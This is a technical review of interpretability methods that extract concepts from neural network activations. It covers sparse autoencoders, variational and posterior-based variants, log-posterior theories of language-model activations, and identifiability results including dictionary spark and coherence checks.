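Non-uniqueness matters more when the researcher wants to explain the result. Suppose that headlines about cherries attract clicks, but headlines about other red or round things do not. A dictionary with a "cherry" atom suggests the right hypothesis, while one with only "red" and "round" atoms suggests two hypotheses that are too broad. Both may still pass a test on new headlines, because some of the red things and some of the round things will be cherries. An editor who acted on them would write about fire engines and footballs,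 which would not attract clicks. To separate the explanations, the researcher would have to compare headlines in which red and round occur together with headlines in which only one of them occurs.

The absence of a concept from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent it, because about a third of the concepts in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries appeared in only one of nine runs. An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to find a hidden bias and then confirm it by experiment, but cannot conclude that the model has no hidden biases because the search found none. Peng and colleagues include auditing among the promising uses, and their argument is strong for finding problems but not for certifying that there are none.

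Claims about a network's internal workings also require more than a useful description. Peng and colleagues cite work that traces the concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. If training the dictionary again would divide the same computation into different concepts, the explanation may describe the dictionary as much as the network. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration, but want evidence of stability before anyone bases causal or safety claims on it. For these claims, intervening on the network is a stronger test than a second training run, because it can show that a direction affects the output even if other dictionaries describe that direction differently.

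## Posterior distributions over concepts in place of single codes, 2025–2026

When the posterior at (1, 1) in the three-atom example is split evenly between "cherry" and "red and round", a sparse autoencoder must still return one list of values. If it returns "cherry", the user sees neither the 50% chance of error nor the competing explanation.

If each concept had its own probability, "red", "round" and "cherry" would each get 50%. This would express the uncertainty but not show that "red" and "round" occur together and exclude "cherry". Capturing these dependencies requires the joint posterior, which has about a million entries for just 20 on-off concepts.

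Some researchers have recently tried to restore the posterior distribution over concepts by training an encoder that returns one. Others argue that a language model's activations already contain it.

### Adding noise before TopK

The most direct design combines a TopK autoencoder with a VAE. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this combination. The encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each concept, draws c = μ + σε, and keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. Training minimises

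‖z − ẑ‖² + β KL(q ‖ Q),

plus a small term that revives dead units. The prior Q is a standard Gaussian.

Baker and Li hoped the noise would lead to more general concepts. A concept whose mean varies little compared with the noise can carry little information, so the noise should blur the distinctions between near-duplicates first.

Public implementations of this design fix σ at one and never sample, which reduces the KL penalty to ½ Σ μᵢ². This makes them ordinary TopK autoencoders with an extra penalty on squared values. Baker and Li confirmed this by training 13 copies of each version. After they matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, the share of variance explained differed by only 0.0003. The squared penalty also does not favour general concepts. If anything, it encourages duplicates, because a value of 2 on one atom incurs twice the penalty of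 a value of 1 on each of two identical atoms.

Turning on sampling and letting the encoder learn σ made reconstruction much worse. The experiments used a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activations, 2,048 concepts and k = 256. The ordinary TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variance, but the best sampled version in the first set of runs explained only 33%. Removing the KL penalty raised this to just 35%, so sampling caused nearly all of the drop.

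TopK is sensitive to noise because many concepts lie close to the cutoff. In a trained autoencoder without noise, the median gap between the last value selected and the first one rejected was 0.0001, while the smallest σ allowed in the sampled model was about 0.05. In one sampled model, two passes over the same activation shared roughly 50 of their 256 concepts, compared with 32 expected by chance. About a quarter of the concepts selected in a pass had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

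Baker and Li then varied the initial noise and tried two other selection rules. The last column shows the overlap between two passes, which is the number of concepts selected in both divided by the number selected in either. The overlap expected by chance is 0.07.

| Selection rule | Variance explained, no sampling | Initial σ = 0.61 | Initial σ = 0.05 | Overlap at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
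| TopK | 90% | 25% | 75% | 0.29 |
| BatchTopK | 95% | 25% | 77% | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU | 92% | 34% | 78% | 0.71 |

JumpReLU's selections were much more stable, but it reconstructed the activations only slightly better. Under heavy noise it also missed its sparsity target, with 122 active concepts instead of 256. At noise levels where it stayed near the target, reducing the noise raised the variance explained from 68% to 78% but hardly changed the overlap. Noise must therefore also harm the reconstruction in some way other than by making selection unstable.

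Variation between passes can be acceptable. Draws from the split posterior at (1, 1) would alternate between "cherry" and "red and round", and every draw would reproduce the point. But the sampled autoencoder adds noise to each concept separately, so a concept that enters the code may not replace the one that drops out. Baker and Li suggest randomising which concepts are active, or using a spike-and-slab prior, which produces exact zeros.

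The experiments covered only one small model, one layer and one sparsity level. One concept in eight was active, which is far denser than in most autoencoders for language models. With a smaller k, the gaps at the cutoff might be wider and the noise less destructive.

### Variance as a gate

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, combined the two designs differently, starting from a weakness of the ordinary VAE. When an observation does not need a concept, the encoder returns the prior for it, as in posterior collapse, so the decoder receives pure noise. If the observation is a cherry, for example, the unused concept "red" adds a random multiple of (1, 0) to the reconstruction. The decoder can prevent this only by giving "red" a weight of zero, which disables it for every other observation too. A VAE therefore tends to use the same set of concepts for every observation,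 whereas a sparse autoencoder can use different ones for each.

Their model, VAEase, gives the decoder (1 − σᵢ)cᵢ instead of cᵢ. σᵢ is near one for an unused concept, so the decoder receives almost exactly zero, and near zero for a concept in use, so the value passes through almost unchanged. Unlike in Baker and Li's model, noise can't change which concepts are active, because the encoder always computes the same σ for the same observation.

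The main theorem covers data that lie on several surfaces, possibly curved, of different dimensions. As the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best solutions of VAEase reconstruct the data arbitrarily well, and the number of concepts they use on each surface exactly equals that surface's dimension. An ordinary VAE can't always do this and tends to use the total number of dimensions on every surface.

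The theorem requires at least as many concepts as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. This is reasonable for a few separate surfaces but not for superposition. If any three of 16 concepts can be active together, their combinations form 560 three-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem requires at least 1,680 concepts where 16 atoms would be enough. The theorem also guarantees only the number of active concepts, which does not show that they are the true ones, because any smooth relabelling of the positions on a surface uses the same number.

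Lu and colleagues first tested the count of concepts on artificial data from three four-dimensional subspaces. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 concepts for the three subspaces, while the ordinary VAE used 13 for each, close to the 12 dimensions of all three combined. A TopK autoencoder with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because it used different sets of four concepts for different points in the same subspace.

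They then trained the same methods on about 2.1 million activations, each with 512 dimensions, from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK, k = 30 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase did better on both measures, including on embeddings of Yelp reviews. Its advantage was less clear on images of clothing, where TopK had a slightly lower error but used more concepts. The concept counts depend on a threshold that separates active from inactive concepts, since few of VAEase's values are exactly zero. Lu and colleagues did not examine what any of the language-model concepts meant, which they considered out of scope.

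VAEase, however, does not supply the missing posterior. At its best solutions, σ is close to either zero or one, so it works as an on-off switch rather than a measure of uncertainty. VAEase also has no ordinary generative model. A code drawn from the prior can't be decoded, because the decoder needs a σ that the encoder has computed from a real observation. Lu and colleagues say they are adapting parts of the VAE for sparse encoding, not for generating data.

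### Inferring concepts while predicting a label

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, kept an explicit generative model and added a second observation. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model classifies images through concepts that nobody has labelled. It assumes that the same hidden concepts c produce both the image z and its class y:

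P(z, y) = Σ Q(c) K(z | c) P(y | c), with the sum running over c.

The ELBO then has one more term than in an ordinary VAE:

E[log K(z | c)] + E[log P(y | c)] − KL(q ‖ Q).

The new middle term rewards concepts that help predict the class. The encoder q(c | z) receives only the image, because the class is known during training but not when the model classifies a new image. This limits the encoder's accuracy. For example, adding the label "fruit" to the point (1, 1) would shift the posterior strongly towards "cherry", but the encoder must return the same probabilities with or without the label.

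Each concept is either on or off. A small network turns image features from a frozen, pre-trained model into a vector for each concept. The probability π that the concept is on is the sigmoid of the inner product between this vector and a learned prototype. The model samples the on-off value and multiplies the vector by it, so an inactive concept contributes nothing to the decoder's input. The vector can hold details such as the colour and size of a vehicle, but it has no distribution of its own, so the posterior covers only whether a concept is present.

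The prior gives each concept a fixed probability of being on, for example 20%. A KL penalty applied to each image separately would pull every concept's probability towards 20% on every image. De Santis and colleagues wanted each concept to be clearly on or off in each image, so they applied the penalty to the average of π over a batch of images. If a concept is certainly on in two images out of ten and certainly off in the other eight, the separate penalties average 0.50 nats, while the batch penalty is zero.

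The missing 0.50 nats is the information that the concept carries about the image. Without it, the objective may exceed the log-likelihood, so it is no longer a true ELBO. The objective also no longer rewards spreading probability over several explanations. A π of 0.98 may therefore reflect the objective's bias towards definite answers more than the evidence in the image.

De Santis and colleagues tested the model on seven image datasets, and it classified images more accurately than the other concept-based models they compared. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes but only 30 concepts, its accuracy was up to 17% higher than the runner-up's. Part of this advantage probably comes from representing each concept as a vector, since the competing unsupervised methods use a single number. The model also reconstructed images at least as well as the two competing methods that have a decoder. Participants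 in a 72-person study found its concepts more intuitive than those of the alternatives.

### Log-posteriors in a language model's activations

Perhaps nobody needs to train a probabilistic encoder for language models, because the model itself has already done the inference. Let x be the text so far and y the next token. If hidden concepts produce both, and x bears on y only through those concepts, the correct prediction is

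P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), with the sum running over c.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that the last-layer activations of a model trained to make such predictions are approximately a linear function of log P(c | x).

This changes the meaning of a concept's value. In a sparse autoencoder's generative model, concepts produce the activation, and a large value means that a concept is strongly present. In this model, concepts produce the text, and the activation records how probable each combination of concepts is. A lower value for "cherry" would then mean that the concept is less certain to be present, rather than more weakly present as in a sparse autoencoder.

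The argument assumes that the concepts are discrete, but they may depend on one another in any way, and different combinations may produce the same text. It also assumes that the model predicts perfectly and computes P(y | x) in the usual way, as proportional to exp(z·g(y)), where z is the last-layer activation and g(y) is a learned output vector for token y.

1. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(y | c) P(c | x) / P(c | x, y) for every c. Take logarithms and average over concepts drawn from P(c | y).
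2. Set the result equal to the model's log-probability, which is z·g(y) minus a normalising term that is the same for every token.
3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The normalising term cancels, which leaves z·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ [P(c | y) − P(c | y₀)] log P(c | x) + constant − remainder.
4. Repeat this for as many tokens as z has dimensions. If the differences between their output vectors are linearly independent, the equations can be solved for z.

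The solution is

z = A log P(c | x) + b − remainder,

where log P(c | x) is a list with one entry for every combination of concept values, A is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and the remainder has passed through the same solution step. Up to this point the argument is exact.

The remainder depends on P(c | x, y), the posterior over concepts given the text and the next token. Liu and colleagues need three further assumptions to neglect this remainder. The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The distributions P(c | y) must be nearly the same for all the tokens used in step 4. For a given text, the log-posteriors after any two of these tokens must also be nearly equal.

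### Where the approximation is weakest

An example with one concept shows how large the remainder can be. Suppose that half of all text is French and that p is the posterior probability that the current text is French. Token y is twice as likely in French text as in other text, and token y₀ is as likely in any text as y is in non-French text. The difference between their log-probabilities is exactly log(1 + p). If p rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, this difference grows by only 0.005, but the log-posterior term grows by 0.77. The remainder cancels almost all of that growth.

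The approximation fails here because a prediction hardly changes once the model is nearly certain, while the logarithm of the small remaining probability keeps falling. The second assumption excludes this case by requiring that the tokens carry less information about the concepts as the uncertainty shrinks. However, the differences P(c | y) − P(c | y₀) are also the coefficients of the log-posteriors in step 3, so making them small shrinks the useful term as well as the remainder. The stated assumptions do not ensure that the remainder shrinks faster.

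The linear relation can also hold when the second assumption fails. That assumption rules out tokens that reveal a great deal about the concept, such as a token y that occurs only in French. For such a token, the difference between the two log-probabilities is log p plus a constant, at any level of certainty. Activations may therefore be closer to linear in the log-posteriors than the proof implies.

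The experiments support the general picture but do not test it closely. In simulations with random networks of binary concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when more observed variables made them less ambiguous. For real models, Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each set, they compared the average direction between the paired activations with the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell the two sides apart. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier's weights aligned with the direction from its own set and much less with the other 26. This result would be likely under any theory in which concepts are directions, because each classifier was trained on the same pairs that defined its direction, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of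 dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

They also used these classifiers to evaluate sparse autoencoders by finding the autoencoder concept that best matched each classifier's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four designs they tried. The best of the four was their own "structured" autoencoder, which allows for dependencies between concepts.

### Unmixing the log-posteriors

Even if the relation were exact, a list of all combinations would be far too long to read. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace it with a separate log-posterior for each concept:

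z ≈ A [log P(c₁ | x), …, log P(cₙ | x)] + b.

The joint posterior over five binary concepts assigns a probability to each of 32 combinations, while separate posteriors need only ten probabilities, two for each concept. Replacing the joint posterior with the separate ones is accurate if the joint posterior is close to their product. Liu and colleagues show that the divergence between the joint posterior and this product goes to zero as the text comes to determine the concepts completely.

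At the point (1, 1), where the posterior is evenly split, this divergence is 1.39 nats. So the approximation is poor when concepts compete to explain the same data, which is when a posterior would add most to a single code. Even when the divergence is small, the log-probabilities of improbable combinations can be badly wrong. The problem with the remainder also affects the proof. The lemma it cites to remove the remainder actually bounds the term that contains the log-posteriors, so under the stated conditions this useful term vanishes as well.

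To check whether text nearly determines the concepts, Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the 27 sets of word pairs and measured how uncertain their predictions were. The uncertainty was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits per concept for Pythia-70M and mostly below 0.15 bits for models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. But the theorem concerns all the concepts together. If a text involved 1,000 independent concepts with 0.1 bits of uncertainty each, the total would be 100 bits, far from zero. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that a classifier's predictions are correct.

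The method looks like a sparse autoencoder with two changes. The encoder is a linear map followed by a normalisation step, without a ReLU or TopK. The sparsity penalty applies to the exponential of each output, because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, while an absent concept has a large negative value. But Liu and colleagues replaced the exponential with smoother functions to keep training stable. When they limited the activations so that the exponential could be used safely, it did slightly worse than the substitute, with a correlation of about 0.70 against 0.73. The training objective does not force the outputs to be valid log-probabilities.

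They trained 32,768 outputs on the last-layer activations of three Pythia models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and compared the outputs with the linear classifiers for the 27 sets. The best version had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, while sparse autoencoders had 0.60 to 0.70. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, its outputs often gave better classifiers, but the differences were not statistically significant. The advantage was more consistent on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data.

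The comparison of correlations favours the new method in two ways. The reference values come from a linear classifier, which an almost linear encoder can approximate more easily than an encoder with a ReLU or TopK can. The evaluation also takes the exponential of every output, although the sparse autoencoders' outputs were not designed to be log-probabilities. A simulation with five known binary concepts gave a similar result (a correlation of 0.81 for the new method and 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder), but it also used linear classifiers as the reference.

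O'Neill and colleagues' rank argument also applies to a nearly linear encoder. A linear map from 512 dimensions can't produce 32,768 numbers that vary independently, and normalisation hardly changes this because it mainly shifts and rescales the whole list. If the model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, the encoder can't recover all their log-posteriors, even with the right matrix A. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only a linear mixture. Recovering the individual concepts uniquely would require further conditions on A, like those in compressed sensing, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a real language model's A meets those conditions.

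## Concept extraction as identifying a generative model, 2026

Whether anyone can unmix the log-posteriors in a language model's activations is a question about identifiability. Researchers had proved identifiability separately for each earlier model, whether it used sparse codes, independent components or auxiliary variables. At the AISTATS conference in May 2026, Squires and Ravikumar presented a framework that gives many of these proofs the same form.

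In this framework, a model is a pair of an unknown prior Q and an unknown decoder K, and the model's posterior H is its concept extractor. A researcher states which priors and decoders are allowed, then looks for an allowed pair whose data distribution matches the real one. The definition does not require sparse codes or a linear decoder, and a concept could be a number, a category or an object such as a graph.

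### Same data, different extractors

The smallest example has two concepts and two observations, u and v. In Model 1, the first concept occurs 75% of the time and produces u two-thirds of the time, while the second concept always produces v. The frequency of u is therefore 0.75 × 2/3, or one half. In Model 2, the concepts are equally common, and the first always produces u and the second always produces v. Squires and Ravikumar compare these two models and give a third, with equally common concepts and a noisier decoder.

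| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of the two concepts | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Chance that each concept produces u | 2/3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Frequency of u | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Posterior after u | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 75%, 25% |
| Posterior after v | 50%, 50% | 0%, 100% | 25%, 75% |

All three models fit the data perfectly. Model 2's extractor always assigns probabilities of 0% or 100%, while Model 1's assigns 50% for half of the data. Renaming the concepts cannot make the two extractors match, because it cannot turn a 50% probability into 0% or 100%.

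Models 1 and 2 differ in where the randomness is. Model 1 becomes Model 2 if a random third of the first concept's occurrences are reassigned to the second. The resulting concepts are equally common, and the decoder has no noise. Squires and Ravikumar call Model 1 Blackwell coarser than Model 2, after David Blackwell's theory of when one experiment is a noisier version of another. They describe the choice between such models as a trade-off between measurement uncertainty in the decoder and natural variability in the prior.

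If a random step T converts one model's concepts into the other's, so that Q′ = TQ and K = K′T, then the two data distributions must agree, because KQ = K′TQ = K′Q′. The converse is false. Models 1 and 3 produce the same data, but no such step connects them in either direction, because solving the equations for T gives a negative "probability", −1/2 one way and −1/8 the other.

### Fixing the noise

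To exclude these cases, Squires and Ravikumar introduce a condition on the decoders they call Blackwell reducibility. Every decoder in the class must work in two stages. First, an injective function, which may differ between models, turns the concepts into an intermediate quantity. Then a noise process, the same for all models, turns this quantity into data. The noise process must turn different distributions of the intermediate quantity into different data distributions.

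Decoders without noise meet the condition because their second stage does nothing. Decoders that add Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance also meet it, as do mixtures of Gaussian clusters. In a mixture, the concept is the cluster, the intermediate quantity is the cluster's mean and covariance, and the second stage draws a point from the corresponding Gaussian.

The condition allows translation between any two models that fit equally well. If they produce the same data through the same noise process, their intermediate quantities must have the same distribution. Because both functions are injective, each intermediate value comes from exactly one concept value in each model. Pairing these concept values gives an invertible function f from the concepts of one model to those of the other.

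Models 1 and 2 cannot both belong to such a class. An injective function would preserve their priors' different weights, so the shared noise process would have to turn two different distributions into the same data distribution, which the condition forbids.

However, this requires the researcher to know the noise distribution. Suppose a single concept has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and the decoder adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. A prior variance of 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.5 give the same data distribution. For an observation z = 2, the posterior mean is 1 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Rescaling the concept does not remove the disagreement, because at any scale an observation reduces the concept's variance by half in the first model and by three-quarters in the second. Fixing the noise variance at 1 excludes the second model by assumption, even if it is the true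 one.

### The intersection theorem

The translation f can still be a complicated function that mixes all the concepts. The data fail to rule it out only if applying f to the concepts gives a prior that the class allows, and some allowed decoder compensates for f so that the data stay the same. By the intersection theorem of Squires and Ravikumar, if only harmless changes meet both conditions, the data determine the concepts up to those changes. The theorem requires the first stage of each decoder to be continuous, and all the priors to give probability zero to the same sets of concept values. In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022), Xi and Bloem-Reddy had already proved a similar theorem for decoders without noise.

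In linear component analysis, the prior makes the concepts independent with variance one, and the decoder is linear and injective. The decoder can compensate for any invertible linear change to the concepts. Many nonlinear changes can preserve the prior, but the only linear changes that keep every variance at one and every correlation at zero are rotations and reflections. When the concepts are Gaussian, rotations and reflections preserve the prior, and the decoder can compensate for them. Comon's condition that at most one concept is Gaussian rules out every rotation that mixes concepts.

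Squires and Ravikumar state that only the order of the concepts then remains undetermined. But the sign of each concept is undetermined too, because reversing it preserves the concept's variance, independence and non-Gaussianity. An engineer who wants to increase a concept would have to find out separately which direction increases it.

In dictionary learning, the concepts form a code with at most k active entries. Every set of up to k concepts must be able to occur, at any strengths. The dictionary's spark must also exceed 2k, so that each point has only one such code. Under these conditions, the proof that the dictionary is unique has three steps.

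1. Both decoders are linear, and each gives every observation only one allowed code, so the translation f must be linear.
2. f must turn every k-sparse code into a k-sparse code. It therefore maps the codes that use one set of k concepts onto the codes that use another set of k concepts.
3. Let k = 2. The plane of codes that use "red" and "round" meets the plane that uses "red" and "large" only along the axis for "red". Each plane becomes another plane of two concepts, and the new planes again meet along the axis of a single concept. The "red" axis therefore becomes one concept's axis, and the same holds for every other concept.

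The dictionary is then determined up to reordering and rescaling of its atoms. This restates Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein's theorem for unlimited data, replacing their count of observations with a condition on the distribution. The result does not depend on the shape of the prior over the allowed codes. However, it does not cover the Laplace prior behind the L1 penalty, because that prior leaves every concept slightly active. If there are more atoms than dimensions, a linear decoder then maps many different codes to the same point.

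| Allowed models | Changes the priors allow | Changes the decoders allow | Changes both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts with variance one, any smooth invertible decoder | Many, including nonlinear mixing | All smooth invertible changes | Many, including nonlinear mixing |
| Same concepts, linear decoder | Many, including nonlinear mixing | All invertible linear changes | Rotations and reflections |
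| Same, with at most one Gaussian concept | Many, but no rotation that mixes concepts | All invertible linear changes | Order and sign |
| At most k active concepts, linear decoder with spark above 2k | Many that keep codes k-sparse | Order and scale | Order and scale |
| A fixed number of clusters, each with its own Gaussian | Order | Order | Order |

In the last row, the concepts stay uncertain although the model is unique. A point halfway between two equal clusters has a posterior of 50% for each, and no amount of data will change that, but every model in the class gives the same 50%.

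A class can fail the test even if many of its models would pass. In the second row, for example, only Gaussian concepts allow rotations that mix them. If the true concepts follow Laplace distributions, the data determine them up to order and sign, even if the class also contains Gaussian priors.

All these results assume that the researcher knows the data distribution exactly. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which scales a classical dictionary-learning algorithm to transformer activations, cites a lower bound on the number of observations needed to learn a dictionary. For Gaussian concept values and Gaussian noise, the bound grows with the square of the number of atoms and is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. At the same noise level, quadrupling the number of atoms therefore raises this bound about sixteenfold.

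### Data that come with attributes

The theorem covers data without labels or context, so it does not apply directly to the iVAE, in which an auxiliary variable changes the prior. Squires and Ravikumar named such weak supervision as a direction for future work. A month after the conference, they and two colleagues pursued this in *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that an observed attribute a, such as an experimental condition, changes the distribution of the concepts but not the decoder.

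Their main tool is the difference log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), which they call the attribute potential. The subtraction cancels everything the two attributes have in common, as subtracting a reference context did in the iVAE proof. A translation between two models must preserve this potential for every observed attribute, so more varied attributes rule out more translations. The iVAE's own argument then shows that only harmless translations remain, which gives the iVAE's result.

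Yi and colleagues prove that two models that agree on the observed attributes must also agree on an unseen one exactly when the equations between their potentials also hold for the new attribute. Suppose the attributes are "French" and "formal", and in every allowed model the potential for both together is the sum of the separate potentials, up to a constant. Models that agree on neutral text, French text and formal text must then agree on formal French text. This no longer follows if some allowed models let the two attributes interact.

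### Training the encoder after the generative model

An identified model has an exact posterior, but it still has to be computed. Without noise, the posterior is the decoder's inverse, which matching pursuit can find if the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary is suitable. With noise, general sampling methods can draw from the posterior. These methods start from scratch for each observation, so Squires and Ravikumar discuss training an encoder, either after the generative model is finished or together with it.

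A finished generative model can generate the data for training an encoder q. Each training pair consists of concepts c drawn from Q and an observation z drawn from K, and the encoder is trained to minimise the average of −log q(c | z) over these pairs. This is the sleep phase of wake-sleep, which minimises KL(H ‖ q), except that the generative model stays fixed while the encoder learns.

If the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean h(z) and a fixed variance, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between h(z) and the code that produced z. The best h(z) is then the posterior mean.

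The alternative is to train on real observations and amortise the MAP estimate. The encoder returns a single code h(z), and training minimises

−log K(z | h(z)) − log Q(h(z)).

With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a Laplace prior of scale b, this becomes, apart from constants,

‖z − Dh(z)‖² / (2σ²) + Σ |hᵢ(z)| / b.

This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty and a frozen dictionary. Training on it therefore means searching for a single encoder that maps every observation to its MAP code.

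Even perfect encoders of these two kinds would give different codes. In the three-atom example with independent on-off concepts, the posterior at (1, 1) assigns 90% probability to "cherry" and 10% to "red and round". The posterior mean is (0.1, 0.1, 1.27), and the MAP code is (0, 0, 1.41). Both decode to (1, 1). The mean gives some weight to "red and round", but it makes all three concepts active. The MAP code is sparse but doesn't show that a second explanation is possible.

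The two approaches also fail differently when the generative model is inaccurate. If an encoder is trained on the model's own samples, its training data may contain nothing like a real activation. Amortised MAP avoids this problem, but it has no correct codes to train on, so it has to find good ones by minimising the loss. In both cases the dictionary is already fixed, so a weak encoder cannot distort it as one did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

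### Training both together

For joint training, Squires and Ravikumar use a form of the ELBO in which the prior can also be learned. The ELBO requires an encoder that returns a distribution, but the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder returns a single code. To connect the two, Squires and Ravikumar take a Gaussian encoder with mean h(z) and variance s² for every concept, and let s go to zero. In their version of this limit, only the reconstruction error remains, which they identify with the classic sparse autoencoder loss.

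A more careful calculation keeps the prior as well. The ELBO is the sum of three terms,

E[log K(z | c)] + E[log Q(c)] + entropy of q.

For n concepts, the entropy of this Gaussian encoder is (n/2) log(2πe s²). It falls to minus infinity as s shrinks, but it does not depend on h(z) or on the dictionary, so it can't affect which encoder or dictionary is best. The first two terms approach log K(z | h(z)) and log Q(h(z)). Maximising the ELBO in the limit is therefore the same as minimising

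‖z − Dh(z)‖² / (2σ²) + Σ |hᵢ(z)| / b,

now over the dictionary and the encoder together. The L1 penalty remains. This derivation differs from that of Squires and Ravikumar, who combine the prior and the encoder's density into one ratio and let the whole term vanish.

To check the result with one concept, let the atom have length one, σ² = 1, b = 2 and z = 1, and compare an encoder that returns 1 with one that returns 0.5. The entropy is the same for both encoders, −3.19 nats at s = 0.01 and −7.79 nats at s = 0.0001. At either width, the other terms favour the encoder that returns 0.5 by 0.125 nats, although reconstruction error alone would favour the encoder that returns 1.

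A loss with only the reconstruction error does suit a TopK autoencoder, whose architecture limits the number of active concepts. This loss corresponds to a prior that is flat over all k-sparse codes, so log Q is the same for each of them. No proper prior can be completely flat over unbounded values, but a very wide one comes close.

The limit also removes the penalty on long atoms, because the term s² Σ ‖dᵢ‖² goes to zero. A deterministic sparse autoencoder therefore needs a separate constraint on atom length, whereas a model trained on the ELBO with s fixed above zero would not.

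The resulting loss also doesn't measure how well the model fits the data. In the limit, the ELBO lies infinitely far below the log-likelihood, so it is no longer a useful bound. Squires and Ravikumar ask for a consistent loss, meaning one that is lowest exactly when the model's data distribution equals the real one. The L1 loss is not consistent, because it keeps falling as the atoms grow unless their length is constrained.

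### Checking a trained dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder does not enforce the spark condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it afterwards. If the learned dictionary has a spark above 2k, the trained model is identifiable among models that meet this condition. They caution that such a guarantee always applies only within a stated class. A model with a lower spark might fit the same data just as well.

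Computing the spark is NP-hard, as both they and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) point out, so a practical check has to use a lower bound on the spark. For example, the bound from mutual coherence μ certifies the dictionary if k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The number of atoms and dimensions limits what this check can achieve, whatever the training method. For m atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

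μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with 20, 40 or 80 active atoms per activation. For each of their dictionary sizes, the bound gives the best result that any dictionary of that size could achieve.

| Model | Dimensions | Atoms | Lowest possible coherence | Most active atoms the check can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 |
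| Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0352 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |

With 40 active atoms, a typical setting, the check must fail in all four cases, and on Pythia it fails even with 20. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that only dictionaries in which every pair of atoms meets at the same angle can reach the Welch bound. It also gives the approximation 1/√d for dictionaries with far more atoms than dimensions. By that approximation, certifying 40 active atoms in a very large dictionary would require more than 6,241 dimensions.

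Real dictionaries fall well short of the ideal. In those that Valentin and colleagues learned for Gemma, a noticeable group of atoms each pointed in almost the same direction as some other atom. A single pair with an inner product of 0.99 reduces the certified number of active atoms to one. Coherence fell when the atoms were learned in successive groups, each fitted to what the previous groups had left unexplained, but no method can bring it below the values in the table.

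Failing the coherence check is weak evidence that the codes are not unique. A random dictionary in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769 with probability one, which would guarantee unique codes with up to 384 active atoms. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the most correlated pair of atoms.

But the exact spark would be a poor test in practice too, because it detects only exact linear dependence. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.99 are still linearly independent, yet exchanging one for the other changes the reconstruction by a squared error of only 2% of the concept's squared strength. The ordinary sparse autoencoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had a normalised squared error of about 6%, so the error left after training could easily hide such an exchange.

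### Checks that allow for error

Some researchers have tried to replace the test on the worst pair of atoms with a test on the codes that occur. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduces an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, argues that a dictionary can contain closely aligned atoms as long as they are not active for the same input. This condition matters for computing codes, since either of two aligned atoms in the same code could account for the same part of the activation. It is not enough for uniqueness, because even if two nearly identical atoms never occur together, a second encoder could use one wherever the first uses the other.

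Nelson and colleagues propose a test that takes this into account, a relaxed version of the restricted isometry property. For two observed codes drawn at random, the dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every code that uses only atoms active in at least one of them, with a relative error in squared length of at most δ. This avoids searching through every possible combination of atoms, most of which never occur. Two training runs must find nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if the test succeeds, the reconstruction is accurate and the observed combinations of atoms are varied enough.

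Applied strictly, this test is still demanding for individual pairs of atoms. The two codes are independent draws, so any two atoms in use will sometimes appear in the same collection. If their inner product is 0.99, δ can't be below 0.99, and the test is almost uninformative. It relaxes the condition on large groups of atoms but not on near-copies. Passing also shows only that a dictionary's codes are reproducible, because the test doesn't refer to the true concepts.

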